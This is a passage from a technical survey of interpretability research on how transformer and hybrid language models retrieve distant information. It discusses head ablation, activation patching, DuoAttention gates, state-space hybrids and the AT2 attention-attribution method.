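A value of 1 means retrieval is gone and the other abilities are intact. LOCOS reached the highest peak of any method in every model.

These questions are only a sentence long, though. The results show that the model doesn't need the heads to answer questions in general, but it could still need them for other uses of a long text, such as keeping track of who is speaking. A stricter control would use a long text and a task that depends on it but doesn't ask for a particular fact.

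### One set of heads for both kinds of retrieval

The top LOCOS heads also contribute to literal retrieval. When Gema and colleagues ablated these heads and ran ordinary needle tests, performance fell in five of the six models, though more slowly than on NoLiMa. They suggest that some heads write the answer in both literal and non-literal tests, and others only in non-literal ones. That would explain the difference, but NoLiMa is also harder, and performance on a harder task may fall sooner when any useful head is missing.

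On other long-text tasks, the better ranking depends on the model. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong questions require tracking an object through a series of movements. Ablating 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Across all six models and both tasks, ablating LOCOS heads lowered accuracy the most in 6 of 12 cases. Ablating the copying heads lowered MuSiQue accuracy more in both Gemma models and in OLMo, but it slightly improved BABILong accuracy in three models.

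*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that heads that mainly match words can also help when no words are shared. The researchers scored Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads by how much of their attention from the question's tokens falls on the answer, and kept the top 16. Across all heads, this score had a rank correlation of 0.70 with an induction score. Masking the 16 heads lowered performance on 32,000-token retrieval tests from 82.5 to 54.4, while masking random heads in the same layers gave a median of 79.3.

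They then let the model reread only the 2,048 tokens that these heads selected. On NoLiMa texts of 8,000 tokens, it scored 34.8, about the same as the 31.7 it scored with the whole text. With a standard search by shared words, it scored 9.0. So the heads don't divide neatly into literal and non-literal retrieval, whichever method selects them.

### The direct-path assumption

Because LOCOS relies on direct contributions, it misses indirect effects and tends to favour heads in late layers. In the Qwen3 models, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads that share keys and values were all in the last quarter of the layers (between layers 29 and 34 of 36 in Qwen3-8B). In Gemma-3-12B, the top ten groups ranged from the first layer to the last.

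Gema and colleagues checked for bias with the tuned lens, which learns a linear map for each layer to estimate the final logits from that layer's residual stream. It can correct for some of what later layers do, but not for nonlinear changes. In Gemma-3-27B, heads in layers 35 to 60 of 62 still tended to score highest after the correction, which also identified two heads in layer 11 that LOCOS had missed.

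The direct-path assumption only partly explains why attention alone did better in that model. Correcting for it closed much of the gap when many heads were ablated, but with few heads ablated, the uncorrected LOCOS ranking did more damage than either alternative.

#### Finding the text before writing the answer

LOCOS also measures heads only at the moments when the model writes the answer. Some of the work happens earlier, while the model is reading the question. Oskin showed this with Mistral-7B by hiding a seven-digit code in a 32,000-token text, together with a keyword that the question repeated. The text also contained three similar codes. Oskin controlled which later positions could attend to the passage with the right code:

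| When the passage was visible | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| From the keyword in the question onwards | 8 of 8 |
| From four tokens before the first digit of the answer | 4 of 8 |
| Only from the step that predicts the first digit | 2 of 8 |
| Throughout the question, but hidden before the answer | 0 of 8 |

The model therefore needed the passage twice, once when it read the keyword and again when it copied the code. The samples are small, but in a second version of the experiment, the model gave 75 correct answers out of 81 when the passage was made visible one position before the keyword, and none when it was made visible one position after.

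LOCOS would give no credit to a head that reads the passage only while the model processes the keyword. Such heads can be far from the output. When Ma and colleagues ranked heads in Llama-3.1-8B using attention from the question, the top two were both in layer 2. LOCOS is probably better at identifying heads that deliver an answer than heads that help to find it.

### Checking the ranking with activation patching

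Activation patching can test a head's effect without assuming a direct path. Gema and colleagues ran the model once with the needle in the text and once with the needle removed or scrambled. They then copied a single head's output from the first run into the second and let the later layers respond:

effect of the head = answer's lead with the copied output − answer's lead without it

The lead is the logit of the right answer's first token minus that of its strongest competitor in the run without the needle. Because this takes an extra run for every head in every trial, they tried it on only two models.

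Late layers also tended to score higher under patching, which suggests that their prominence isn't just an artefact of the direct path. But the two methods' top-ten lists shared only 2 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B. Two random lists of ten from Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads would share 0.09 heads on average, so the overlap is well above chance, but it is far too small to trust any one head's position in the ranking.

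The low overlap is consistent with the ablation results, because the two tests measure different things. Patching restores one head while all the others lack the needle, so a head that works only in combination with others will seem unimportant. Ablation removes 50 heads together from an otherwise normal run. If performance collapses, the set must include heads that the remaining ones can't replace, but this could happen even if 30 of the 50 contributed nothing.

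Self-repair is another reason a head's direct contribution in a normal run, which LOCOS measures, doesn't show how the model would respond if that head alone changed. In *Copy Suppression*, ablating three heads that copy names changed the direct contributions of all the later heads.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It selects heads with a fast approximation of patching, then ablates growing sets of them to measure the effect on behaviour. In Llama-3.1-70B, the approximation and full patching agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads, so head rankings can be quite stable when the intervention is essentially the same. The disagreement between LOCOS and patching probably comes more from what they measure than from random noise, although those two methods were compared on a different model and task.

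Gema and colleagues accept that the top LOCOS heads matter as a group but may not each matter individually. For example, LOCOS ranks several first-layer heads in Gemma-3-12B highly while patching does not, and they can't explain why. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, or other heads may do the same job when patching changes only one head.

### Words and descriptions at longer distances

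All of the LOCOS scores come from texts of at most 5,000 tokens, and Oskin's other experiments suggest that non-literal retrieval changes drastically in longer texts. Those experiments used the same kind of hidden code with three similar decoys, but with two kinds of question. One repeated the keyword, and the other described the item without sharing any content word with the passage, for example by asking about "the pet" when the text mentions "the cat".

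| Question and distance | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens back | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Description, 5,000 tokens back | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| Description, 20,000 tokens back | not reported | 17% | 75% |
| Description, farthest test | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| Shared word, farthest test | 89% | 94% | 94% |

The farthest test was at 32,000 tokens for Mistral-7B and 128,000 for the Llama models. Most percentages are based on 81 or 82 trials, but the 94% for Llama-3.1-8B is based on only 16. The prompts included a worked example; without it, the two smaller models found 11% and 16% of the described items at the farthest distance. Both rates are below the 25% expected from choosing one of the four codes at random, so the models weren't simply confusing the right item with the decoys.

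Descriptions worked over longer distances in larger models, but not at 128,000 tokens. The curves aren't perfectly comparable, since Llama-3.1-8B's farthest test used text from novels and its shorter tests used different filler. This doesn't affect the contrast between words and descriptions at the farthest distance, because both kinds of question were about the same items.

Moving the right passage closer didn't help. When Oskin changed the stored positions of distant passages so that they appeared just beyond the latest 8,000 tokens, Mistral-7B answered 24 of 25 questions that used the keyword, but only 1 of 25 that used a description. Letting the model first write down the name of the described thing did help, raising Mistral-7B from 9 to 56 correct answers out of 81 and Llama-3.1-8B from 13 to 61. When Oskin supplied the correct name, Llama-3.1-8B found the code in all 59 trials. The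 models could usually turn the description into a word and use the word to find the passage, but they rarely did both without writing the word down.

Other models show a similar decline on NoLiMa. Ma and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.7 at 8,000 tokens, 15.5 at 32,000 and 1.4 at 128,000, although they had to cut the longest texts slightly to fit the model's limit. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the unmodified Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6 at 4,000 tokens to 4.0 at 32,000. LOCOS uses only the trials that the model answers correctly, so at 4% accuracy, 100 trials would leave about four to score.

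Oskin tested only three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, so other transformers may be able to retrieve by description at 128,000 tokens. To find which heads do this, researchers would need to apply LOCOS to an open model that still answers such questions at that distance.

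## Limiting how far heads and layers can reach

Ablating a head removes everything it does, including its attention to nearby tokens. To test whether a model needs the head's long-range attention, researchers keep the head, hide distant tokens from it, and measure how much worse the model performs. The usual restriction is streaming attention, in which a head can attend only to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. The first tokens stay visible because they usually include an attention sink, and hiding the sink would disturb the head for reasons unrelated to distance.

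The head from the story about Mara favours "cellar" over "attic" by 0.55, of which 0.33 comes from the distant word. Zeroing the head removes the full 0.55. If the head can instead attend only to the first four tokens and the latest 256, it loses "cellar" at position 9, and softmax scales up the weights of the other three positions to make up for the missing 0.15. The head still favours "cellar" by 0.26, because the recent words "key" and "the" also support it. The restriction therefore removes 0.29, which is close to the 0.33 from the distant word.

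Researchers can limit how far heads and layers reach during or after training. A model trained under the limit can learn to compensate, so a small drop in performance shows only that a model of that design can do without the longer reach. To learn what an existing model relies on, researchers have to restrict that model.

### Models trained with a shorter reach

The earliest experiments restricted small models during training and are now mostly of historical interest. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, let each head learn its own reach. Their models read text one character at a time. Before normalising a head's attention weights, they multiplied each one by a mask that depends on the distance x:

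mask(x) = (R + z − x) / R, limited to values between 0 and 1

Here z is the head's learned span, and R, which they set to 32, controls how gradually the mask fades. With z = 100, characters up to 100 back count in full, a character 116 back counts half, and anything 132 or more back is invisible. A penalty in the training loss keeps the spans short:

penalty = λ / M × sum of z over all heads

M, the number of heads per layer, was 8, and λ was usually 0.000002. Extending one head's span by 1,000 characters therefore adds 0.00025 to the loss, so training lengthens the span only if better predictions offset that increase.

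In a 12-layer model that allowed spans of up to 8,192 characters, the average learned span was only 314 characters, or perhaps 55 words. The model still predicted text better than an earlier 12-layer model with a fixed span of 512, at 1.11 bits per character compared with 1.18 (lower is better). When the limit was 4,096, the lowest five layers stayed at the minimum reach of 32 characters, while a few heads in higher layers reached back several thousand.

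A head may learn a short span even if distant text would have been useful to it. All spans start at zero, and a small change in z affects the mask only in the 32 characters where the mask fades. A head therefore gets no direct training signal about a useful character 3,000 positions back until its span has grown almost that far. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had to reduce λ in the runs with the highest limit because the spans weren't growing past 4,000.

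Rae and Razavi (2020), in *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?*, set the reach of each layer by hand. They used Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores vectors from earlier stretches of text so that later ones can attend to them. Normally every layer has a long memory. Rae and Razavi shortened it to 128 positions in some layers and trained a new model for each arrangement, always with the same number of parameters. These are the results for an 18-layer model on Wikipedia articles, where lower perplexity means better prediction:

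| Layers with long memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| all 18 | 18.3 |
| 3, spread evenly | 18.4 |
| the last 3 | 18.6 |
| the first 3 | 20.1 |

Keeping one sixth of the long memories worked almost as well as keeping all of them, as long as they weren't all in the lowest layers. A 24-layer character model gave a similar result, reaching 0.9846 bits per character with 24 long memories and 0.9916 with 4 spread evenly. Twelve long memories in the lower half of that model did worse than a single one in the last layer.

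Rae and Razavi suggest that a model has to determine what to search for before it can search far back. For example, it may need to assemble characters into a name before looking for the name's previous occurrence. The Wikipedia model took whole words as input and showed the same pattern, so assembling characters can't be the whole explanation.

Long reach in every layer may even have hurt slightly. The character model improved to 0.974 with four long memories and 512 positions in the other layers. But Rae and Razavi trained each arrangement only once, and both studies measured average prediction. Most characters and words can be predicted from nearby text, so a model could fail on many of the rare long-range cases without changing its average much.

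### DuoAttention: a gate on each head's reach

*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang et al., 2024) restricted the heads of already trained transformers in order to save memory. A model normally stores the keys and values of every earlier token, which takes about 137 GB for a million tokens in Llama-3-8B. A head limited to streaming attention needs only those of a few hundred tokens.

To find heads that can be limited safely, they compute each head's output with full attention and with streaming attention, then mix the two:

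head output = α × full attention + (1 − α) × streaming attention

Each gate α is a number between 0 and 1 and starts at 1. Training changes only the gates. During training, streaming attention covers the first 128 tokens and the most recent 256.

Ordinary text provides little information about the gates, since most of its tokens are predictable from nearby words. Xiao and colleagues therefore hid ten passkeys, each a random sequence of 32 words, in long passages from books and had the model repeat them all at the end. The texts ranged from 1,000 tokens to the longest each model could handle. The training loss has two parts:

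loss = squared difference between the original and gated models' final vectors + 0.05 × sum of all gates

The first part covers only the passkey tokens at the end. The second pushes every gate towards zero, so a gate stays open only if closing it would change the answer enough.

In a simplified case with one head, the final gate value depends on how much error restricting the head causes. Suppose fully restricting the head causes a squared error of c, and replacing a share 1 − α of its output causes an error of c(1 − α)². The loss is then c(1 − α)² + 0.05α, which is smallest at α = 1 − 0.025/c. An error of 0.25 gives a gate of 0.9, and an error of 0.05 gives 0.5. If c is 0.025 or less, the gate closes completely.

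After 2,000 training steps, Xiao and colleagues choose a cut-off τ based on the share of heads the user wants to keep at full attention. Heads with gates above τ keep full attention and count as retrieval heads, and the others switch entirely to streaming attention. Because the user sets this share, it does not measure how many retrieval heads the model has.

#### Why grouped heads share a gate

In Llama-2-7B, each of the 32 heads in a layer has its own keys and values, and therefore its own gate. In Llama-3-8B, four heads share one set of keys and values. If one of the four needs a distant token, the model must keep that token's key and value, so restricting the other three saves no memory. Xiao and colleagues therefore use one gate per group, or 256 gates for the model's 1,024 heads.

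A high gate on a group doesn't show which of its four heads needs the distant text. Sharing a gate also inflates the proportion of heads that seem to need full attention. If 5% of heads retrieved distant text and were scattered at random among groups of four, about 19% of the groups would contain at least one such head.

#### Results with a quarter or half of the heads

A long-context Llama-2-7B with full attention in 25% of its heads performed comparably to the unrestricted model on needle-in-a-haystack tests. Xiao and colleagues kept full attention in 50% of the groups for a version of Llama-3-8B that accepts about a million tokens, again with comparable results. These proportions are far higher than the 3–6% of heads that passed Wu and colleagues' copying test. Some of the difference comes from grouping and the choice of cut-off, and a head can also matter at long range without copying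 the exact token.

Restricting half the groups also had little effect on other abilities. Llama-3-70B scored 79.35% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, with half its groups restricted and 79.38% without restriction. *ZIGZAGATTENTION* (Liu, Zhang and Song, 2025) reports that the long-context Llama-3-8B scored 39.45 on LongBench with half its groups restricted and 39.78 without restriction.

Liu and colleagues then used the same gates to decide which whole layers to restrict. With streaming attention in half of the layers, the average LongBench score changed little, to 38.44, but some individual scores changed more. The score on one set of questions about single documents fell from 29.32 to 23.70, while both code-completion scores rose by about 7 points. So heads that benefit from a long reach seem to share layers with heads that don't.

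#### Gates compared with attention scores

Xiao and colleagues also compared two ways of selecting heads, with their gates and by attention patterns, using the same passkey data for both. They tested Mistral-7B on an eight-word passkey placed at 100 depths in a 30,000-word text. The heads selected with gates preserved retrieval much better. They also did better than heads selected with gates trained to predict ordinary text.

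*HydraHead* (2026) also keeps full attention only in selected heads. It avoids selecting them by attention patterns because those patterns don't show what a head writes or how later components use it. The gates can detect these effects because the loss compares the model's final vectors.

Another advantage of training all the gates together is that each gate in DuoAttention adjusts while the others are closing. Ghaddar and colleagues found that rankings from an intact model, by contrast, become unreliable once many heads lose their reach. The comparison is still somewhat biased towards the gates, since Xiao and colleagues trained and tested them on the same kind of task.

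A low gate also doesn't mean that the head was idle in the original model. If two heads copy the same passkey, the penalty may close one gate and leave the other open. And streaming attention can miss dependencies on the beginning of a text. Because the first 128 tokens are always visible, every head could still attend to "cellar" at position 9, so restricting the head that retrieves it would make no difference.

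### Hybrids of attention and state-space layers

Some models have limited reach built in. A state-space layer reads the text in order and summarises it in a state h of fixed size:

h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

y(t) = C(t) h(t) + D(t) x(t)

Here x(t) is the layer's input at position t and y(t) is its output. The model learns A, B, C and D, which usually depend on the current token. The layer can in principle carry information over any distance, but all of it has to fit in the state. If A shrinks the old state by 1% per token, 37% of a token's trace is left after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000.

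State-space layers are one kind of recurrent layer, a layer that carries a state from token to token. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers, which can look up individual tokens. Many recent open models, including Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra, are hybrids. Researchers can remove attention from a hybrid without cutting off all communication between positions, which is what happens when attention is removed from an ordinary transformer.

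#### Removing attention heads

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention heads in three hybrid models: RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. At each step, they kept the heads with the lowest entropy and zeroed the rest. With no attention heads left, all three models scored 0% on needle-in-a-haystack tests. Giving the models the text and question twice, which can help recurrent models, made no difference.

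Jamba retrieved almost perfectly with only 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer. The threshold is unclear because the paper puts Jamba's collapse at 4 heads in one passage and at 6 in another. On MMLU, Jamba scored 6 points below normal with 5 heads per layer and about 42 below with none. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, Jamba did slightly better with no attention heads than with 5. Michalak and Abreu think that choosing heads by entropy may leave an incomplete mechanism that adds noise.

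They conclude that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The prompts had at most 4,096 tokens and all used the same needle. Attention in the RecurrentGemma models is local, reaching only 2,048 tokens. Zeroing a head also removes its attention to nearby tokens, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of long-range attention.

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, trained small hybrid models of roughly 200 million parameters. Every other layer had full attention, and the rest were recurrent or could attend only to a window of recent tokens. Restricting the full-attention layers to about 2,048 tokens after training made the models much worse at predicting tokens that depend on distant text. Restricting the other layers to the same distance had little effect,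 even when they were recurrent.

#### Keeping 20 of 512 heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, started with an ordinary transformer, Llama-3.2-1B. They zeroed its 512 heads one at a time and ranked them by the damage to key-value retrieval, a test in which the model looks up the value paired with a given key. They kept the top heads, replaced the others with state-space heads, and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original:

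| Attention heads kept | Key-value retrieval | Facts from web pages | MMLU | Last word of a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 39.2 | 50.7 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 42.1 | 54.2 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 55.0 |
| all 512, after the same kind of training | 99.4 | 75.3 | 45.0 | 56.0 |
| original model | 99.3 | 78.6 | 46.0 | 60.1 |

Ten of the 512 attention heads (2%) restored almost all of the performance on key-value retrieval, the test used to select them. They recovered less on the other tasks. On MMLU, they closed only half the gap between the hybrid with no attention heads and the retrained model with all 512. Scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense barely depended on the number of attention heads.

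Bick and colleagues then zeroed heads in the hybrid that kept 20 attention heads. They called a head critical if key-value accuracy fell below 70% without it. Eleven of the 20 attention heads were critical, compared with 5 of the 492 state-space heads. Nearly a third of the critical heads were therefore state-space heads, although the researchers take the result as confirmation that retrieval stays in the attention heads. Removing one of these state-space heads, in layer 9, cut accuracy to 1.6%, and only three attention heads reduced accuracy further when removed.

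Shrinking the state in each state-space head also lowered key-value accuracy. With 20 attention heads, accuracy fell from 99.3% at a state size of 64 to 90.0% at 8 and 72.6% at 4. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that the state-space heads still contribute to retrieval, and they tested only models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

An attention head can be critical to retrieval without attending to distant tokens. Bick and colleagues describe retrieval as two steps. In a list of prices, a "gather" head first copies "scallops" and "50" into the line break that follows them. An "aggregate" head then attends to the right line break from far away. Zeroing the gather head breaks retrieval, but restricting it to streaming attention might not, because it only needs the current line. Induction works similarly, since its long-range attention depends on a previous-token head.

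### Long-range dependencies that retrieval tests miss

If retrieval fails without attention, the model needs attention for that test, but this doesn't show that attention carries every influence of earlier text. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, separated these two claims in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. After each model read a context, they deleted either the attention layers' stored keys and values or the recurrent layers' states, and kept the other. The model then read and answered a question normally.

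When the models had to look up a value or an item in a list, keeping only the keys and values preserved 64–98% of normal accuracy, while keeping only the recurrent states preserved none. When the context was an instruction to answer in a particular language, the recurrent states alone preserved 70–80% of normal performance, and the keys and values alone preserved about 1%. With only the keys and values, the models could still name the requested language if asked, but they answered in English.

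Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in a state that never occurs normally, which could itself cause part of the failure. To check this, Afendulev and colleagues combined the keys and values from one context with the recurrent states from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first context in the language requested by the second. This is strong evidence that the two kinds of memory have different roles, but the contexts were small dictionaries and short instructions, so the result is weak evidence about contexts of thousands of tokens.

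*Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found a similar split in Qwen3.5 with more ordinary tasks. Ablating attention did more damage to answering questions from a text, and ablating recurrent layers did more damage to predicting the text of books.

#### Recurrent layers can help with retrieval

Recurrent layers also contribute to some kinds of retrieval. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied questions that need two lookups. For example, a story might say that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. To answer where the ball is, the model has to find "Alice" and then use her name to find "garden". They took the residual stream at the last token of one story and inserted it into another, where Alice was somewhere else. The model tended to answer with Alice's location in the second story, which shows that the inserted vector carried "Alice" as a key for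 the next lookup.

Tracing the key through four hybrid models showed that recurrent layers carried it forward and an attention layer used it to find the answer. In Nemotron-H, attention layers accounted for 95% of the shift towards the answer, although they make up only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between positions. Ablating attention would show that retrieval fails without these layers, but not that the recurrent layers supply the key they use. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) likewise found that transplanting a recurrent state can change which entry the attention layers retrieve.

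Some recurrent layers can do the lookup themselves. Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this raised the odds of the answer that matched the new fact by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. With no later attention layer to retrieve the fact, the recurrent layers must have read it from their own memory. The effect is modest, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that only attention retrieves.

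### How training decides which layers retrieve

How layers divide the work also depends on which layers learn first. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained hybrids with two recurrent layers and two attention layers to repeat five digits after a gap of 64 or 8,192 spaces. To measure a layer's contribution, they replaced its output at the answer position with its output from a run with a different digit, and recorded how far the correct digit's lead fell.

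The recurrent layers came to dominate, even with the longer gap. When Shen and colleagues froze these layers partway through training, the attention layers quickly started to retrieve. The researchers propose that once one kind of layer can do the task, the remaining error is small and gives the other kind little to learn from. In support of this, freezing the recurrent layers eventually made the gradients in the attention layers about ten times larger than in a normal run.

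The attention layers could also keep an early lead. If the recurrent layers were frozen before step 125 and unfrozen after step 500, the attention layers kept improving. If the recurrent layers were frozen later than step 125, the attention layers lost ground again after the unfreezing.

These models have only 3.6 million parameters, and the task is unusually easy for a recurrent layer, which only has to remember five digits while reading nothing but spaces. Real text keeps adding information to the state, so the models trained on natural text are more relevant. Shen and colleagues froze the recurrent layers for the first eleventh of training in hybrids of up to 1 billion parameters. The largest model's RULER score rose from 32.75 to 36.04, and the smaller models also improved.

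They then trained DuoAttention gates on two versions of a 510-million-parameter hybrid and switched its 12 groups of attention heads to streaming attention, starting with the groups that had the lowest gate values. In the normally trained version, accuracy collapsed only when the last group was switched. In the version with early freezing, it fell sharply when they began switching the last three. Shen and colleagues therefore count one retrieval head in the first version and three in the second, though each is a group of four heads that share keys and values. Both versions had the same architecture, so the number of retrieval heads depended on the training schedule. Attention still mattered for retrieval in both versions, whereas in the digit task the recurrent layers took over most of the retrieval.

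Qiao and colleagues found a related effect in hybrids that combine full-attention layers with layers limited to a window of recent tokens. Retrieval heads formed later when the window was 2,048 tokens than when it was 128. They call this "Large-Window Laziness" and suggest that a wide window already contains most of the information needed to predict the next token, so the full-attention layers get less training signal for searching farther back. With enough training, the differences in long-context performance largely disappeared.

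### Applying the results to ordinary transformers

DuoAttention's results apply most directly because it tests ordinary transformers with frozen weights. Models trained with restrictions can behave differently from models restricted after training. Rae and Razavi shortened the memory in five sixths of the layers with almost no loss in performance, whereas Qwen3-8B failed most needle tests when Ghaddar and colleagues limited three quarters of its heads after training. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but Rae and Razavi's models could adapt to the restrictions during training, unlike Qwen3-8B.

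The location of useful long-range heads may also differ between models. Long memories in the lowest layers helped Rae and Razavi's models little, yet three of the 20 heads that Bick and colleagues kept from Llama-3.2-1B are in its first layer. Some of these may be gather heads with a short reach, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. DuoAttention's test could show whether each head needs a long reach, but only if the model's heads don't share keys and values, or if each head in a group has its own gate.

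Findings about hybrids are the hardest to transfer to ordinary transformers. The attention layers in Afendulev and colleagues' hybrids couldn't make the model follow a language instruction without the recurrent states. Ordinary transformers follow such instructions with attention alone, so the failure must come from how the hybrids learned to divide the work between attention and recurrence, not from a general limit of attention.

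Qiao and colleagues compared hybrids with an ordinary transformer trained on the same data. They trained a simple classifier to identify the needle from the residual stream after each layer, at the last token of the question. The classifier's accuracy rose gradually across the middle layers of the ordinary transformer, while in the hybrids almost all of the increase came at full-attention layers in the middle of the model. Long-range retrieval can therefore look concentrated in a few layers of a hybrid simply because few of its layers are good at it.

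## Using attention to predict which earlier text mattered

DuoAttention's gates show which heads need access to distant text, but someone checking a model's answer usually wants to know which parts of the text the answer depended on. The direct way to find out is to remove sentences and see whether the answer becomes less likely, but this takes dozens of runs for every answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) proposes AT2, a method that needs less computation. It learns once how much to rely on each head, then uses attention weights alone to predict the effect of removing text.

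### Measuring influence by deletion

In deletion-based methods, a sentence influenced an answer if removing the sentence makes the model less likely to produce that answer. Testing sentences one at a time takes 200 runs for a 200-sentence text, and it misses pairs of sentences when either one is enough to produce the answer without the other.

A common alternative is to remove a random half of the sentences, record the answer's probability p, and repeat this with different random halves. Researchers then fit a simple model to the results:

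predicted log-odds of the answer = constant + sum of the scores of the sentences that remain

The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), and each sentence's score is its estimated influence. The scores apply only to this answer, so the next answer needs new runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 to 256 runs per answer.

They judge any set of scores by two measures. The top-k drop tests the sentences at the top of the ranking:

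top-k drop = log p(answer, full text) − log p(answer, text without the k highest-scoring sentences)

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the sentence scores together. It is the rank correlation, across many random deletions of sentences, between the answer's actual probability after each deletion and the sum of the remaining sentences' scores.

### One coefficient per head

AT2 starts from each head's attention to each sentence. For one answer token, it adds up the head's attention weights on all the tokens of the sentence. It then averages these sums over the answer's tokens, which gives A_h(s) for head h and sentence s. The sentence's score is a weighted sum over every head in every layer:

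score of s = sum over all heads of θ_h × A_h(s)

The coefficient θ_h can be negative and is the same for every text. If all the coefficients are equal, AT2 ranks sentences by plain average attention, and training starts from there:

1. The model answers 2,000 prompts, and AT2 treats each sentence of an answer as a separate target.
2. For each prompt, AT2 hides a random half of the tokens from every head in every layer, and does this 32 times.
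3. Each time, it records the probability of the original answer sentence.
4. It adjusts the coefficients so that the summed scores of the visible tokens correlate as strongly as possible with the log-odds of the answer.

Training the coefficients takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes (runs of the model over a text). Repeated deletion needs at least 32 forward passes per answer for similar quality, so training uses less compute overall after about 2,000 answers. The coefficients are specific to one model, but the code package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, includes links to trained coefficients for a few popular models.

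Here is an invented example with two heads and two sentences from the story about Mara. Suppose training has given head 1 a coefficient of 1 and head 2 a coefficient of 0.1:

| Sentence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average attention | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mara hid the spare key in the cellar" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| "It had rained since Monday" | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Average attention ranks the weather first, and AT2 ranks the key first. Deleting the sentences shows which ranking is right:

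| Visible sentences | Probability of "cellar" | Sum of average attention | Sum of AT2 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| only the key | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| only the rain | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| neither | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The top-1 drop is log 0.95 − log 0.27 = 1.26 for AT2 and 0.03 for average attention, which wrongly removes the sentence about the weather. The LDS is 1 for AT2 and 0.8 for average attention. Average attention gets a high LDS despite choosing the wrong sentence because any positive scores will predict that the answer is likelier when more of the text is visible. An LDS is therefore informative only when compared with the LDS of random scores.

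### Results on answers and on HotpotQA

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of four datasets of news summaries and questions about documents. AT2 consistently did better than average attention, and it also beat a method based on input gradients. It was about as good as repeated deletion with many runs, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did quite poorly.

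Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those trained on examples of the task itself, and coefficients learned for single tokens also worked for whole sentences. Fast implementations of attention don't store the attention weights, so AT2 may have to recompute them. Even then, it takes less than half as long as one forward pass.

They then used AT2 to shorten prompts. Each question in HotpotQA comes with several passages, but only two are needed. The model first answered with all the passages, AT2 scored them, and the model answered again with only the highest-scoring ones. Over 4,000 questions, selecting passages with AT2 improved the answers more than selecting them by average attention or by 32 deletions. For this test, they trained the coefficients on HotpotQA.

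This works even though AT2 keeps the passages that influenced the first answer, whether or not that answer was right. A likely explanation is that the model often attends to the right passages but still answers badly because the others distract it. Ye and colleagues found something similar when they raised the attention scores of tokens that retrieval heads had already picked out.

### What a large coefficient means

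In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, and head 4 in layer 19 attends to the three distances in the match report. If a head like this has a large coefficient, its attention is a useful indicator of which text mattered, but the coefficient doesn't show that the head retrieved the answer.

One reason is that credit can shift between heads with similar attention with little effect on the predictions. Suppose a third head always attends exactly as head 1 does, but only head 1 writes anything useful. Coefficients of 1 and 0 for the two heads give the same scores as 0 and 1, or even 3 and −2. Training starts with equal coefficients, so it would give each of the two heads 0.5. The predictions would be perfect, but half the credit would go to a head that writes nothing useful.

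Hiding text also differs from disabling a head. When AT2 hides the sentence about the key during training, no head in any layer can attend to it, so the damage is the combined effect of losing every route from that sentence to the answer, including relays through other positions. Disabling head 1 blocks only the routes through head 1, and other heads may compensate. AT2's training never disables a head, so it provides no direct evidence of what disabling one would do.

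Relays can also make AT2 miss a sentence. If an early head copies "cellar" to position 2,500 and the answer token reads it from there, hiding the first sentence still ruins the answer. But AT2 uses only the attention from the answer to the sentence, which may be close to zero. Rollout was designed to follow such relays, but AT2 can detect them only if some head also attends from the answer to the original sentence.

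Researchers have to intervene on attention heads to choose them by their effects. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) looks for the evidence behind answers about long documents that contain text and images. It scored every head on 90 labelled examples, both by how selectively the head attended to the evidence and by causal mediation analysis, which measures the effect of intervening on the head. The heads chosen by intervention consistently led to better attributions than those chosen by attention.

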